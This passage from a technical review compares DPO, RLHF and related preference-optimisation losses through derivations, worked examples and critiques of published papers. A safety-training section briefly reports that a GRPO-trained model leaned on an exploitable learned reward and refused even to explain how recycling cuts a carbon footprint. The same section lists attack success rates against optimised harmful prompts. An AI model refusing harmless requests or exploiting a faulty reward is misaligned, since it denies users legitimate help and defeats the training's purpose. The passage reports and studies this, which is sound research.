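Azar and colleagues tested this with three responses, a, b and c, and one label for each pair: a beat b, b beat c, and a beat c. They trained for 18,000 steps and repeated each run ten times. At every β they tried, DPO ended up putting all the probability on a. IPO stayed near the reference model when β was large.

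In that experiment, each response had its own adjustable parameter. A language model uses the same parameters for all its pairs, so conflicting labels on similar pairs can keep its margins finite. Developers also usually stop DPO long before its margins become extreme. The experiment shows where DPO's loss leads if training continues, but not how far a normal training run gets. Azar and colleagues left tests on language models to future work.

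In theory RLHF has the same weakness, since its reward model minimises the same loss. Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF is more robust in practice because reward models underfit. Regularisation keeps their scores finite, so the KL penalty still has an effect. For example, suppose the trained reward model scores A 3 points above B. With β = 10, the optimal policy raises the odds of A against B by a factor of only e^0.3, or about 1.35.

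DPO would produce the same odds if its training stopped at a margin of 3. The protection therefore comes from limiting the fit to the labels, which either method can do. RLHF has a practical advantage because its two stages are separate, so a developer can stop training the reward model early and then train the policy for as long as necessary without increasing the reward difference. In DPO, stopping early to limit one pair's margin also ends training on pairs the policy has not yet learned.

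*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) supports the idea that an explicit reward model can help in this way. Its method trains the policy on a fixed dataset to match its implicit rewards to an explicit reward model's scores, so each margin has a finite target. The policy became more robust to variations in preference data quality and showed modest but consistent gains even on unbiased data. Since the method is offline, like DPO, fresh samples cannot explain the improvement.

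### Changing the loss on the margin

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, define a different family, GPO. It keeps DPO's margin and fixed pairs but allows other loss functions:

minimise E[ f(margin) ], averaged over the pairs in the dataset

The function f should be convex, meaning it curves upwards or is straight, and it must slope downwards at zero so that training starts by raising the margin. DPO uses the logistic loss, f(z) = log(1 + e^(−z)). IPO uses (z − 1)², where the target is 1 instead of 1/2 only because Tang and colleagues scale β differently. Another method, SLiC, uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − z), although its original version also includes a supervised term.

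These three losses respond differently to the same labels. The table gives each loss's best margin for a prompt with two equally common responses, using Tang and colleagues' scale for IPO.

| Labels won by the better response | DPO | IPO | SLiC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | anything from −1 to 1 |
| 73% | 1.0 | 0.46 | 1 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 0.98 | 1 |
| 100% | infinite | 1 | 1 or more |

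DPO's best margin grows with the strength of the preference, without an upper limit. IPO's also grows with it but never exceeds 1. SLiC's depends only on which response the majority prefers.

GPO and ΨPO are easy to confuse because both include DPO and IPO as special cases. ΨPO applies its function to people's preference probabilities and averages over the policy's own responses, while GPO applies its function f to the margin and averages over the dataset. No choice of f produces RLHF's reinforcement-learning stage, because a GPO loss never uses samples from the policy.

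Tang and colleagues prove that RLHF and GPO give the same policy when both use the same loss f from the family. RLHF fits a reward model with f, then finds the policy that maximises the KL-regularised objective for that reward. GPO minimises f applied directly to the margin. IPO, for instance, has an RLHF counterpart whose reward model uses a squared loss. DPO's equivalence to RLHF therefore comes from a general substitution that does not depend on the logistic loss.

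The shape of f determines how strongly the loss holds the policy to the reference model. As the margin grows, the logistic loss pushes it up more and more weakly but never stops. The hinge loss stops pushing at 1, and the squared loss pushes the margin back down if it goes above 1. While the policy is still close to the reference model, any smooth f behaves almost like IPO's squared loss, with β multiplied by |f″(0) / f′(0)|. This factor is 1/2 for DPO and 1 for IPO, so at first DPO needs about twice the β to hold the policy equally close to the reference model.

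This restraint differs from RLHF's KL penalty. Near the reference model, a GPO loss penalises the squared change in log-ratios on the dataset's responses. Tang and colleagues show that the gradient of the KL divergence comes from the same squared penalty, but measured on the policy's own responses. A policy can therefore stay close to the reference model on the dataset and still drift from it on the text it writes. In their summarisation experiments, the two measures moved together when β was large, but much less closely when β was small.

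They then compared six losses on the same task, with an 11-billion-parameter preference model as the judge. For each loss they varied β, trained for 20,000 steps and tested the policy every 2,000 steps. As the policy moved away from the reference model, its win rate rose and then fell. Every loss reached a similar peak at a similar KL divergence. The best β was about 1 for the squared loss and its truncated version, and about 10 for most of the others. In a second test, where a version of Google's PaLM 2 judged 2,000 summaries, the losses again performed about equally well, and β mattered more than the choice of loss.

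Anyone who compares DPO and IPO at the same β may therefore mistake a difference in regularisation for a difference in quality. Tang and colleagues' results cover only summarisation, but they suggest that the logistic loss is not essential to DPO's success. *RePO* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) adds to this evidence by using a ReLU, which is flat on one side and a straight line on the other, so each pair gets either a full-strength update or none. The model still learned from preferences, without DPO's sigmoid weighting or an explicit regularisation term. Rafailov and colleagues had found that removing the weighting could make the output degenerate, so the ReLU's cut-off may prevent this as the weighting does.

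The loss does not even have to be convex. The Savage loss, one of the six, is not, because it levels off for pairs that the policy ranks very badly. *DPO Unchained* (2025) covers such losses in a still wider family, which has three separate parts: two proper losses and a function describing how people choose. A loss is proper if it is lowest on average when the predicted probability equals the true one. In this framework, a DPO-style method does not have to assume Bradley-Terry or any other specific model of human choice.

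The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) confuses the two main families. It credits Azar and colleagues with "the ΨPO objective" but defines it as a convex function of the margin, which is GPO. Its formulas for DPO, IPO and SLiC are correct for GPO but would not work in the original ΨPO, where DPO corresponds to the log-odds and IPO to the identity.

Raheja and Pochhi also present several other methods as special cases, but their own formulas show that these do not fit the definition:

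- KTO learns from single responses marked good or bad, so it has no pairs and no margin.
- SimPO drops the reference model and divides each response's log-probability by its length.
- ORPO adds a supervised fine-tuning loss.
- GRPO uses reinforcement learning on fresh samples.

*Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) also puts SimPO and KTO outside the family of losses it studies. The survey is more useful for classifying methods by their preference model, regularisation and data.

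### RLHF as win-rate optimisation

Zhang and Ranganath (2025) organise the field around the win rate in *Preference learning made easy*. They prove that some form of win rate is the only way to evaluate a model while respecting both people's preferences and how common different cases are in the data. They class RLHF as win-rate optimisation because, under Bradley-Terry, its expected reward is a kind of win rate, measured in log-odds instead of probabilities. They do not class DPO this way, because lowering its loss doesn't necessarily raise the win rate.

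This is consistent with the shared optimum, because two objectives can have the same best policy and still evaluate other policies differently. The table uses the earlier example with U, V and W, with β = 1 and DPO data in which each pair is equally common.

| Policy | Probabilities of U, V, W | DPO loss | RLHF objective | Win rate against the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.500, 0.300, 0.200 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 50% |
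| Shared optimum | 0.179, 0.292, 0.529 | 0.51 | 1.03 | 63% |
| Almost never writes U | 0.002, 0.355, 0.643 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 69% |

The last policy does better than the reference model on both the RLHF objective and the win rate, but its DPO loss is worse. People choose U over V 27% of the time, while this policy's implicit rewards imply that they almost never do. DPO's loss penalises this error heavily because U is still common in the dataset. RLHF's objective gives U little weight because the policy rarely generates it. The policy's win rate is even higher than that of the shared optimum, which wins less often because it stays closer to the reference model.

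Real training rarely reaches the exact optimum, so these disagreements can affect the resulting model. RLHF should have an advantage, because any increase in its objective means a better trade-off between reward and divergence. But Zhang and Ranganath found that win-rate optimisation underperformed in practice because the objective was hard to optimise. In their experiments with the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, a run's training loss predicted its win rate better than did the choices that define the optimum: β, the function applied to the preference probability, and the classifier that supplied the preferences.

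Part of this pattern is expected, since a lower loss on a win-rate objective almost automatically means a higher win rate. The more informative result is that the choice of target mattered less than how close training came to it. Rafailov and colleagues' film-review experiment also suggests this, since PPO did worse than DPO even with the true reward. Both results come from small models, and better reinforcement learning could change them.

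### What the objective leaves open

Membership of the GPO family does explain why so many different losses work at all. Each one trains a classifier to predict which response people chose. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, use standard results about classifiers to show what a low DPO loss guarantees. They measure accuracy as how often the policy, compared with the reference model, shifts the odds towards the response people prefer. This accuracy is at most √(2 × excess loss) below the best possible, where excess loss is the policy's average loss minus the lowest that any predictor could reach. An excess of 0.01 allows a shortfall of up to 14 percentage points.

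As Wills and colleagues note, a good result on this measure doesn't guarantee good responses, because it measures only the change in the odds between two responses. The reverse doesn't hold either. The policy in the table that almost never writes U has a high DPO loss, yet it shifts the odds in the right direction on all three pairs.

Two runs with the same objective can also have different optima, because the optimum can depend on the training data. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) shows that at DPO's optimum, each response's predicted win rate against the distribution of responses in the dataset must equal its actual win rate. Under Bradley-Terry, this distribution doesn't affect the optimum, as the example with U, V and W showed, but otherwise the optimum can change with it.

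The objective also doesn't determine how a network generalises to new prompts and responses. Yang and colleagues cite work by Lin and colleagues (2024) in which DPO's implicit reward generalised significantly worse than an explicit reward model when the data changed, even though both were predicting the same kind of choice.

The starting model can matter more than the choice of loss. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) compared DPO models with the original instruction-tuned model from the same family, excluding ties. When DPO started from a supervised fine-tuned model, it won 82% of comparisons for Qwen but only 54% for Google's Gemma. When it started from the instruction-tuned model itself, it won 47% for both, so it didn't improve on its starting point in either family.

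## Are both methods forms of contrastive learning?

Contrastive learning trains a model to score a positive example above negative ones. A model that matches photographs with captions, for example, learns to score a photograph's own caption above captions written for other photographs. DPO fits this description because its loss falls as the chosen response becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. RLHF fits less obviously, since its reinforcement-learning stage scores each response separately. But its gradient also compares responses, and algebra shows how closely it matches DPO's. Several papers derive both methods from a single statistical quantity, though under stronger assumptions.

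### The two gradients

Suppose the policy writes two responses to a prompt, y₁ and y₂, with rewards r₁ and r₂. Leave out the KL penalty for now. A policy-gradient method moves the parameters along ∇log π(y), the direction that makes a response more likely, in proportion to the reward minus a baseline. A baseline leaves the average update unchanged as long as it doesn't depend on the response it applies to, so each reward can be the baseline for the other response:

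½ [ (r₁ − r₂) ∇log π(y₁) + (r₂ − r₁) ∇log π(y₂) ] = ½ (r₁ − r₂) · ( ∇log π(y₁) − ∇log π(y₂) )

The KL penalty amounts to subtracting the implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref), from each reward. If m is the implicit reward of y₁ minus that of y₂, the full update is:

RLHF: ½ ( r₁ − r₂ − m ) · ( ∇log π(y₁) − ∇log π(y₂) )

DPO's update for one labelled pair raises the chosen response and lowers the rejected one, with a weight of β · σ(−margin). Under Bradley-Terry, y₁ wins a share σ(r₁ − r₂) of the labels and y₂ wins the rest, and the two kinds of label push in opposite directions. Their average is:

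DPO: β ( σ(r₁ − r₂) − σ(m) ) · ( ∇log π(y₁) − ∇log π(y₂) )

Both updates follow the same difference of gradients and stop when m equals the true reward difference. They differ in how strongly they weight the correction of an error. The table gives the two weights for β = 1 and a true reward difference of 1.

| Current margin m | RLHF weight | DPO weight |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 3.00 | 0.72 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
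| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.50 | −0.15 |
| 5 | −2.00 | −0.26 |

RLHF's weight grows in proportion to the error, while DPO's levels off because of the sigmoid. For small rewards and margins, the sigmoid is almost linear with slope 1/4, so the two weights are nearly proportional.

The source of the pairs matters more than the sigmoid. It explains most of the difference between the two methods in the earlier example, where the policy wrote W only 1% of the time. RLHF mostly raised V, while DPO, with pairs from the reference model, mostly raised W. If DPO's pairs came from the current policy, its updates to U, V and W would be −0.11, +0.09 and +0.02. RLHF's updates were −0.25, +0.20 and +0.05, so DPO's would point in almost exactly the same direction, at a little under half the size.

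GRPO resembles training on labels in another way. It divides each response's advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. With two responses, this cancels the size of the reward difference, so the reward part of the update depends only on which response scored higher.

This algebra holds for any reward, whether or not it comes from human preferences, and for any policy, including the ones that Christiano and colleagues trained to play Atari games. The contrastive form explains why only differences in reward matter, but not why the resulting text is better.

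### Deriving both losses from mutual information

Lv, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning* that RLHF and DPO both maximise a lower bound on mutual information. The International Conference on Machine Learning lists the paper for 2026 under the title *The Secret Engine Behind RLHF*.

Mutual information measures how much one random variable reveals about another. It is the KL divergence between their joint distribution and the distribution they would have if they were independent:

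I(Y; Z) = KL( P_YZ ‖ P_Y P_Z )

Two fair coins that always land the same way have a mutual information of log 2, or 0.69. For two independent coins, it is 0.

Calculating this directly requires the probabilities themselves, but a result by Donsker and Varadhan gives a lower bound that needs only samples:

KL(P ‖ Q) ≥ E_P[T] − log E_Q[e^T]

T, called the critic, is any function that scores each sample. The bound is exact when T equals log(P/Q) plus any constant. For the matching coins, a critic that gives 1 to matching results and 0 to the rest yields the bound 1 − log((e + 1)/2) = 0.38, which is valid but loose. Mutual Information Neural Estimation (MINE) trains a neural network as the critic to make the bound as tight as possible.

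Lv and colleagues assume that one language model, π_chosen, wrote the chosen responses and that another, π_rejected, wrote the rejected ones. They want the policy to have high mutual information with π_chosen and low mutual information with π_rejected. They apply the bound with chosen responses as the samples from P and an equal mixture of chosen and rejected responses as the samples from Q. Using the mixture lowers the bound by log 2. With one response of each kind, the estimate becomes:

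T(chosen) − log( e^T(chosen) + e^T(rejected) ) = log σ( T(chosen) − T(rejected) )

If the critic is a reward model, this is RLHF's reward-model loss with the sign reversed. Lv and colleagues get DPO by setting the critic to log(π/π_chosen) for the chosen response and log(π/π_rejected) for the rejected one, then replacing both denominators with the reference model and multiplying by β.

For the reinforcement-learning stage, the derivation uses the same critic in the original bound. The second term becomes −log E[π/π_chosen], where the expectation is over the policy's responses. Moving the logarithm inside the expectation turns this term into −KL(π ‖ π_chosen). Replacing π_chosen with the reference model π_ref then gives E[T] − KL(π ‖ π_ref), which has the form of RLHF's objective.

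### Does the derivation hold?

Mutual information is defined for two random variables with a joint distribution, but two language models are just two distributions. In an appendix, Lv and colleagues define a sample from the joint distribution as a prompt with a chosen response, and the comparison sample as the same prompt with a response from the mixture. The policy then appears only as a source of prompts. The bound measures how far the chosen responses are from the mixture, which depends on the dataset and not on the policy.

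It is also an uninformative bound on mutual information. A distribution's KL divergence from an equal mixture that includes it is at most log 2, and the bound subtracts log 2. So the bound never exceeds 0, even with a perfect critic, and mutual information is never negative.

The switch to the reference model is the weakest step. Lv and colleagues justify it by assuming that π_chosen is the reference model reweighted by exp(αr), and that r is the implicit reward of the policy being trained, plus a constant. The critic log(π/π_chosen) then equals (1 − αβ) · log(π/π_ref), plus a constant. But this assumes the implicit reward, which the derivation was supposed to explain. It also makes π_chosen change whenever the policy does, although the chosen responses are fixed.

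Lv and colleagues treat the rejected response in the same way. If π_rejected is a reweighting by the same formula, it is identical to π_chosen. If the reweighting instead uses exp(−αr), which gives more weight to low rewards, the multiplier for the rejected response is 1 + αβ. DPO multiplies both log-ratios by the same β, so neither reading gives the DPO loss.

Lv and colleagues acknowledge that the reinforcement-learning step uses an approximation. It moves the logarithm inside the average, which can only raise the estimate, so the result may no longer be a lower bound. They show that the error is small when π/π_ref varies little between responses, and suggest that this is why PPO uses clipping, but PPO clips the ratio between the new policy and the previous one, not π/π_ref. The argument fits RLHF's KL penalty better, because it keeps the policy near the reference model. Also, under the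 appendix's definitions, the first term averages over chosen responses from the dataset, whereas RLHF averages the reward over the policy's own responses.

The step to the reward-model loss correctly shows that a Bradley-Terry reward model is a contrastive classifier with one positive and one negative example. The rest of the argument is closer to an analogy than a derivation.

A revised version of *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning* includes a "starvation" theorem, which states that the bound gives almost no useful update for a response that the policy almost never writes. The paper applies this result to both PPO and DPO, and links it to the claim that RLHF often adds no reasoning ability beyond the starting model's. The result is correct for RLHF, but the ordinary policy gradient already shows it, since a response that never appears in the samples cannot contribute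 to an update. The result is wrong for offline DPO. In the example above, W received DPO's largest update despite having a probability of 1%, because it was in the dataset.

### MIO

Lv and colleagues also used their account to design a new method, Mutual Information Optimisation (MIO). MIO replaces the Donsker-Varadhan bound with an estimator based on the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each of two distributions with their average. In a test on pairs of correlated Gaussian variables, with one negative sample, the new estimator had much less noisy gradients but was not consistently more accurate.

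Write ρ for π/π_ref, the factor by which the policy has changed a response's probability. The MIO loss for a pair is:

log(1 + 1/ρ_chosen) + ½ log(1 + ρ_chosen) + ½ log(1 + ρ_rejected)

Unlike DPO's loss, this loss depends on more than the margin. Its first two terms are lowest when the chosen response is exactly twice as likely as it was under the reference model, so the loss raises the response's probability when it is below that level and lowers it when it is above. This opposes the fall in the chosen response's probability that often occurs in DPO.

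MIO, which came from an account meant to unify RLHF and DPO, also has a different optimum from theirs. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the best ρ for a response is its frequency among the chosen responses divided by its frequency among all responses. If the pairs come from the reference model, the best policy therefore has the same distribution as the chosen responses. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses has the same target, as does best-of-2 sampling with human judges. In the example with U, V and W, this policy would write W 30% of the time, compared with 53% at the optimum that RLHF and DPO share when β = 1.

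Lv and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on about 64,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of general prompts with GPT-4's judgements, and tested it on eight mathematics and reasoning benchmarks. Compared with the supervised model and eight other preference methods, MIO came first on five benchmarks and second on two. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it scored 40.2%, against 36.5% for DPO and 41.8% for KTO. But it led by only 0.03 percentage points on two of the five benchmarks where it came first, and on another of the five every model scored below 0.25%.

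The revised paper adds two more starting models. MIO came first on seven of the eight benchmarks with Llama-3-8B and on all eight with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, again often by less than one point. These results are reasonable evidence that MIO protects mathematical ability when the training data are general. They don't support the mutual-information account, because the term that keeps the chosen response's probability from falling could produce the same benefit however it was derived.

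*InfoPO*, by Xiao, Ge and colleagues, describes another mutual-information method that avoids the Bradley-Terry model. Xiao and colleagues blame that model for DPO's overfitting and weak results on reasoning tasks. Mutual information can therefore motivate several losses, not only DPO's.

### Measuring the distance between good and bad responses

If the joint distribution doesn't include the policy, the mutual-information bound measures only how chosen responses differ from rejected ones. *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise* (Haldar, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from that difference. It describes RLHF, DPO and related methods as estimators of the divergence between D⁺, the distribution of safe or preferred responses, and D⁻, the distribution of harmful or less preferred ones.

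Their framework uses f-divergences, a family of measures with the form D_f(P ‖ Q) = E_Q[f(P/Q)], where f is convex and f(1) = 0. The KL divergence is one member. Another is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. Every f-divergence has a formula like Donsker and Varadhan's, in which a critic tries to tell samples of P from samples of Q. Haldar and colleagues use the policy's implicit reward r̂ as the critic, which gives the loss:

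−E[ g(r̂) ] over D⁺ + E[ f\*(g(r̂)) ] over D⁻

Here f\* is the convex conjugate of f, and g is any suitable increasing function. The lowest possible value of the loss is −D_f(D⁺ ‖ D⁻). The data determine this divergence, so training doesn't change it, but training does make the policy a better classifier of the two kinds of response.

In slides for the paper, Haldar and colleagues match existing methods to divergences. KTO, which needs no pairs, estimates the total variation distance. Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO), which trains the implicit reward to classify responses one at a time, estimates the Jensen-Shannon divergence. DPO estimates a "DPO-induced divergence", which is not a standard one. The framework also led to a new method based on the KL divergence, the KL-Divergence Optimizer (KLDO).

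According to Haldar and colleagues, this account explains why aligned models represent safe and harmful prompts differently. The internal representations of the two kinds of prompt overlap in Qwen2.5's base model but form separate clusters in the instruction-tuned version. Haldar and colleagues measure this separation with the Bhattacharyya distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as the overlap shrinks.

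The most detailed measurements come from *f-GRPO & Beyond*, a follow-up by Haldar, Mei and colleagues (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-7B on a dataset of compliant responses and refusals, then attacked it with harmful prompts from two benchmarks. For one of them, AdvBench, an algorithm also optimised the wording of the attacks. The GRPO run used a learned reward model.

| Method | Divergence | Separation | Successful attacks, AdvBench | Successful attacks, SALAD |
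|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 2.5 | – | – |
| DPO | DPO-induced | 5.8 | 37% | 79% |
| KTO | total variation | 6.0 | 21% | 68% |
| BCO | Jensen-Shannon | 8.5 | 14% | 45% |
| KL version of the loss above | KL | 8.3 | 22% | 57% |
| GRPO | – | 4.6 | 62% | 67% |

Every method increased the separation, and attacks tended to succeed less often on models with greater separation. A summary of *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise* on the website Paper Notes gives a correlation of −0.82 between separation and successful SALAD attacks in the original experiments.

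However, any successful safety training should produce separation. A model can't refuse harmful prompts and answer safe ones without representing some difference between them, and this is equally true after supervised fine-tuning on the right responses. A model that refuses everything can resist attacks without representing that difference. In the follow-up, one model trained by reinforcement learning had a separation of only 6.3, but 1.5% of the AdvBench attacks on it succeeded, compared with 21% for KTO at nearly the same separation.

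The training data also had a large effect on separation. According to the Paper Notes summary, a Qwen model had a separation of 9.2 after training on compliance and refusal pairs, and 3.3 after training on ordinary preference pairs. The divergence account predicts this difference, but we would expect it from common sense too, since refusals and compliances are easier to tell apart than two ordinary answers.

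### Does the choice of divergence matter?

KLDO's loss is the Donsker-Varadhan bound with the sign reversed, so minimising the loss tightens the bound. The argument for KLDO is that the KL divergence keeps increasing as two distributions move far apart, whereas DPO's divergence levels off. The same summary reports tests on five models of up to 7 billion parameters, in which KLDO had the best average rank for robustness (1.4), followed by BCO (1.6), and DPO came last (3.8). On Qwen2.5-1.5B, KLDO allowed 0.2% of AdvBench attacks and 50% of SALAD attacks, compared with 4.6% and 59% for DPO, with no loss of helpfulness on two chat benchmarks.

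BCO's result is hard to reconcile with this argument, because the Jensen-Shannon divergence also levels off and can never exceed log 2. The follow-up gives the KL divergence even less support. Of the six divergences it compared, KL had the lowest combined score for robustness and usefulness at both model sizes. For the 7-billion-parameter model, KL scored 51, compared with 54 for BCO and 66 for the Pearson χ² divergence, the best of the six. The KL version in these tests used the general f-divergence formula, which differs slightly from KLDO's loss, so this isn't an exact replication.

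The theory doesn't predict these differences, as Haldar and colleagues acknowledge in the follow-up. In its list of optima, the best implicit reward for the KL, reverse KL and Jensen-Shannon versions is the same, log(D⁺/D⁻), apart from a constant. For the Hellinger distance it is half as large, which only changes the effective β. DPO has the same optimum as the first three if the chosen and rejected responses are independent draws from D⁺ and D⁻. Yet among the three versions with the same optimum, separation in the 7-billion-parameter model ranged from 8.3 to 14.3. The gap must come from how each loss behaves with limited data and training.

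The framework also leaves out information when either response in a pair can win. D⁺ and D⁻ record how often each response wins and loses, but not which responses it was compared with. In the earlier example of U, V and W, with β = 1 and pairs drawn from the reference model, W wins 76% of its comparisons, V wins 57% and U wins 35%. A loss that treats responses separately would fit the log-odds of these figures, which differ by 0.88 between U and V and by 0.87 between V and W. DPO recovers the true difference of 1 in both cases because it keeps the pairs together. With ordinary preference labels, DPO therefore has the same optimum as RLHF, while BCO's optimum is only close to it.

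### Extending the account to reinforcement learning

The loss in the divergence account is offline, and in the follow-up Haldar and colleagues try to extend it to reinforcement learning. Their method, f-GRPO, samples a group of responses from the policy, uses those with above-average rewards to represent D⁺ and the rest to represent D⁻, and then trains the policy on a version of the loss above. They prove that, under ideal conditions, the average reward rises each round until the policy writes only the highest-reward responses.

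The two groups of responses are defined so that they never overlap, which means their divergence is always at its maximum, whatever the rewards are. Estimating the divergence therefore provides no information, and the useful part of f-GRPO is its update.

f-GRPO also has a different endpoint from RLHF. In the example with U, V and W, it would end with a policy that always writes W. With β = 1, that policy does worse on the KL-regularised objective than the reference model. Like MIO, f-GRPO came from a theory meant to connect existing methods, but it does not share their optimum.

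f-GRPO gave small gains over GRPO on mathematics problems with checkable answers. Haldar and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-Math on three datasets, with six divergences for each combination of model and dataset, and f-GRPO had a better average rank than GRPO in 30 of the 36 cases. With the smaller model and one of the harder datasets, GRPO scored 60.6% on the MATH500 benchmark and the six versions of f-GRPO scored between 61.2% and 61.9%.

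The differences were larger in safety training, where the reward came from a learned model that a policy could exploit. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO refused even to explain how recycling reduces a person's carbon footprint. When Haldar and colleagues combined f-GRPO with the offline loss in equal parts, the 7-billion-parameter model scored between 53 and 66 overall, depending on the divergence, compared with 38 for GRPO and 43 for DPO. The preference data seem to have kept the policy from relying entirely on a faulty reward, a benefit that doesn't depend on interpreting either loss as a divergence.

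### Density ratios, and pairs that nobody judged

The most useful idea in these papers is that a classifier trained to tell samples of P from samples of Q estimates the density ratio P/Q, or how much more likely each sample is under P than under Q. DPO trains such a classifier, with the implicit reward as its score.

Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, apply this idea to the policy. They divide the target policy by the reference model, normalise the result, and call it the differential information distribution. They prove that if preferences follow Bradley-Terry with β log(π\*/π_ref) as the reward, DPO's log-ratio is the only form of reward with which preference training recovers the target π\*. The same condition links preferences to the optimal policy in the original DPO derivation, so the theorem mostly restates that result in reverse.

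The new result is a formula for the rejected responses. If the chosen responses come from the reference model, the rejected ones should come from a distribution proportional to π_ref · (π_ref/π\*)^β. For the shared optimum in the example with U, V and W, the rejected response should be U 78% of the time, V 17% and W 4%. Developers can't use the formula directly because it requires knowing the target policy in advance. But it shows that DPO can reach a better policy than the one that generated its chosen responses.

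Won and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on two instruction datasets, using either the usual log-ratio or a version without the reference model. Training with the log-ratio led to higher scores from a separate reward model. They conclude that the preferences describe the change from the reference model to the target rather than the target itself. But dropping the reference model also removes the constraint that keeps the policy close to it, which could be a simpler explanation for the result.

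They also propose that following instructions requires high-entropy differential information, which spreads probability over many responses, while answering factual questions requires the low-entropy kind. They built a variant of DPO that keeps the chosen response's probability from falling. It had lower estimated entropy than most of the DPO runs, did better on factual questions, and usually did worse on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult chat prompts. But among the ordinary DPO runs, the one with the highest estimated entropy had the lowest Arena-Hard score on both datasets, which is the opposite of what the theory suggests.

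Density ratios do help with pairs that nobody has judged. In part of Olmo 3's DPO data, the chosen response comes from a large model and the rejected one from a small model, so no person or AI judge compared the two. Let P be the large model's distribution and Q the small model's, and suppose the two models write their responses independently. Among all the times that responses a and b appear together, the share in which a is the chosen one is:

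P(a)Q(b) / ( P(a)Q(b) + P(b)Q(a) ) = σ( log(P(a)/Q(a)) − log(P(b)/Q(b)) )

This is exactly the Bradley-Terry model, with log(P/Q) as the reward. The theorem about the shared optimum therefore applies, even though the labels show which model wrote a response, not which response is better. With unlimited data, the optimal policy for RLHF and DPO would be proportional to π_ref · (P/Q)^(1/β).

That reward could not have come from the shared optimum alone. Training on it also favours anything the large model does more often than the small one, including habits of style and formatting. With β = 0.1, if the large model is twice as likely as the small one to write a response, that response's probability is multiplied by 1,024 before normalisation.

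The rejected responses should therefore matter as much as the chosen ones. If the large model wrote both responses in every pair, P/Q would be 1 throughout, and DPO with enough data would leave the policy at the reference model. Supervised fine-tuning on the same chosen responses would still move the policy towards the large model.

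## Do the methods still agree when the model or the data fall short?

The proof that DPO and RLHF share an optimum relies on conditions that no real training run fully meets. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, concludes that the relative merits of the two methods depend on how expressive the models are, how much data there is, and whether the models are misspecified, meaning that no model in the class matches the target. Several papers keep the Bradley-Terry model of people's choices and remove one of the other conditions to see which method does worse.

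### When the policy class is too small

If no available policy can produce the right margin on every pair at once, DPO has to compromise, and the mix of pairs in the data affects the result. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, prove that it picks the policy that minimises:

Σ n(y, y′) · KL( p\*(y ≻ y′) ‖ p̂(y ≻ y′) )

Here n(y, y′) is the number of comparisons between y and y′ in the data, p\* is the true probability that people prefer y to y′, and p̂ is the probability implied by the policy's margin. DPO projects the true reward function onto the set of implicit rewards that its policies can express, and pairs with more comparisons affect the result more.

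Gopalan and colleagues show what can go wrong with three responses, whose rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The starting policy is uniform, and the policy has a single parameter θ:

π(1), π(2), π(3) ∝ e^θ, e^(−θ), 1

Raising θ makes response 1 more likely and response 2, the best one, less likely. The margin is βθ for 1 over 3, −βθ for 2 over 3, and 2βθ for 1 over 2. The true differences are 1, 2 and −1. With β = 1, fitting all three would require θ to be 1, −2 and −0.5 at the same time.

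If nearly all the comparisons are between responses 1 and 3, DPO settles close to θ = 1. It correctly learns that response 1 is better than response 3, but it can only do this by making response 2 less likely. Reinforcement learning instead lowers θ and makes response 2 more likely, because the gradient of the expected reward at the start is ⅓ × (1 − 2) = −⅓.

The table gives the outcomes for β = 1. The RLHF row assumes that the reward model has learned the true rewards.

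| Policy | θ | Probabilities of 1, 2, 3 | Expected reward | KL-regularised objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DPO, only 1 and 3 compared | 1.00 | 0.67, 0.09, 0.24 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| DPO, all pairs equally common | −0.43 | 0.21, 0.48, 0.31 | 1.17 | 1.11 |
| RLHF | −1.00 | 0.09, 0.66, 0.25 | 1.42 | 1.15 |
| Best policy of any kind | – | 0.24, 0.67, 0.09 | 1.58 | 1.31 |

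DPO trained on lopsided data produces a policy worse than the one it started from, even with unlimited labels and exact optimisation. RLHF with an accurate reward model cannot end up worse than its starting policy, because keeping that policy incurs no KL penalty.

The failure requires very lopsided data. If the other two pairs are equally common, DPO moves in the wrong direction only when comparisons of 1 with 3 make up more than about 65% of the total. Drawing both responses from the uniform starting policy would make all three pairs equally common, and DPO would then improve the policy, though by less than RLHF. But preference datasets often contain responses from other models, so their mix of pairs can differ greatly from what the starting policy would produce.

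### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number δ to the implicit reward of each response in the dataset. The loss can then fit a reward difference that the policy cannot express. Without a restriction, the δ values could fit all the labels and leave the policy unchanged, so AuxDPO requires that:

Σ π_ref(y) · δ(y) · ∇log π_ref(y) = 0

This means adding δ to the reward would not change the direction in which RLHF first moves from the reference model. In the example, the condition forces δ to be the same for responses 1 and 2, so the true difference of −1 between them must come from the policy. This gives 2βθ = −1, and so θ = −1/(2β) for any mix of pairs, as long as the comparisons link all three responses.

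The proof that AuxDPO matches RLHF holds only when β is large and the policy stays close to the reference model. The two methods nearly agree at β = 10, where AuxDPO gives −0.050 and RLHF gives −0.053, but at β = 1 AuxDPO gives −0.5, half of RLHF's −1.00.

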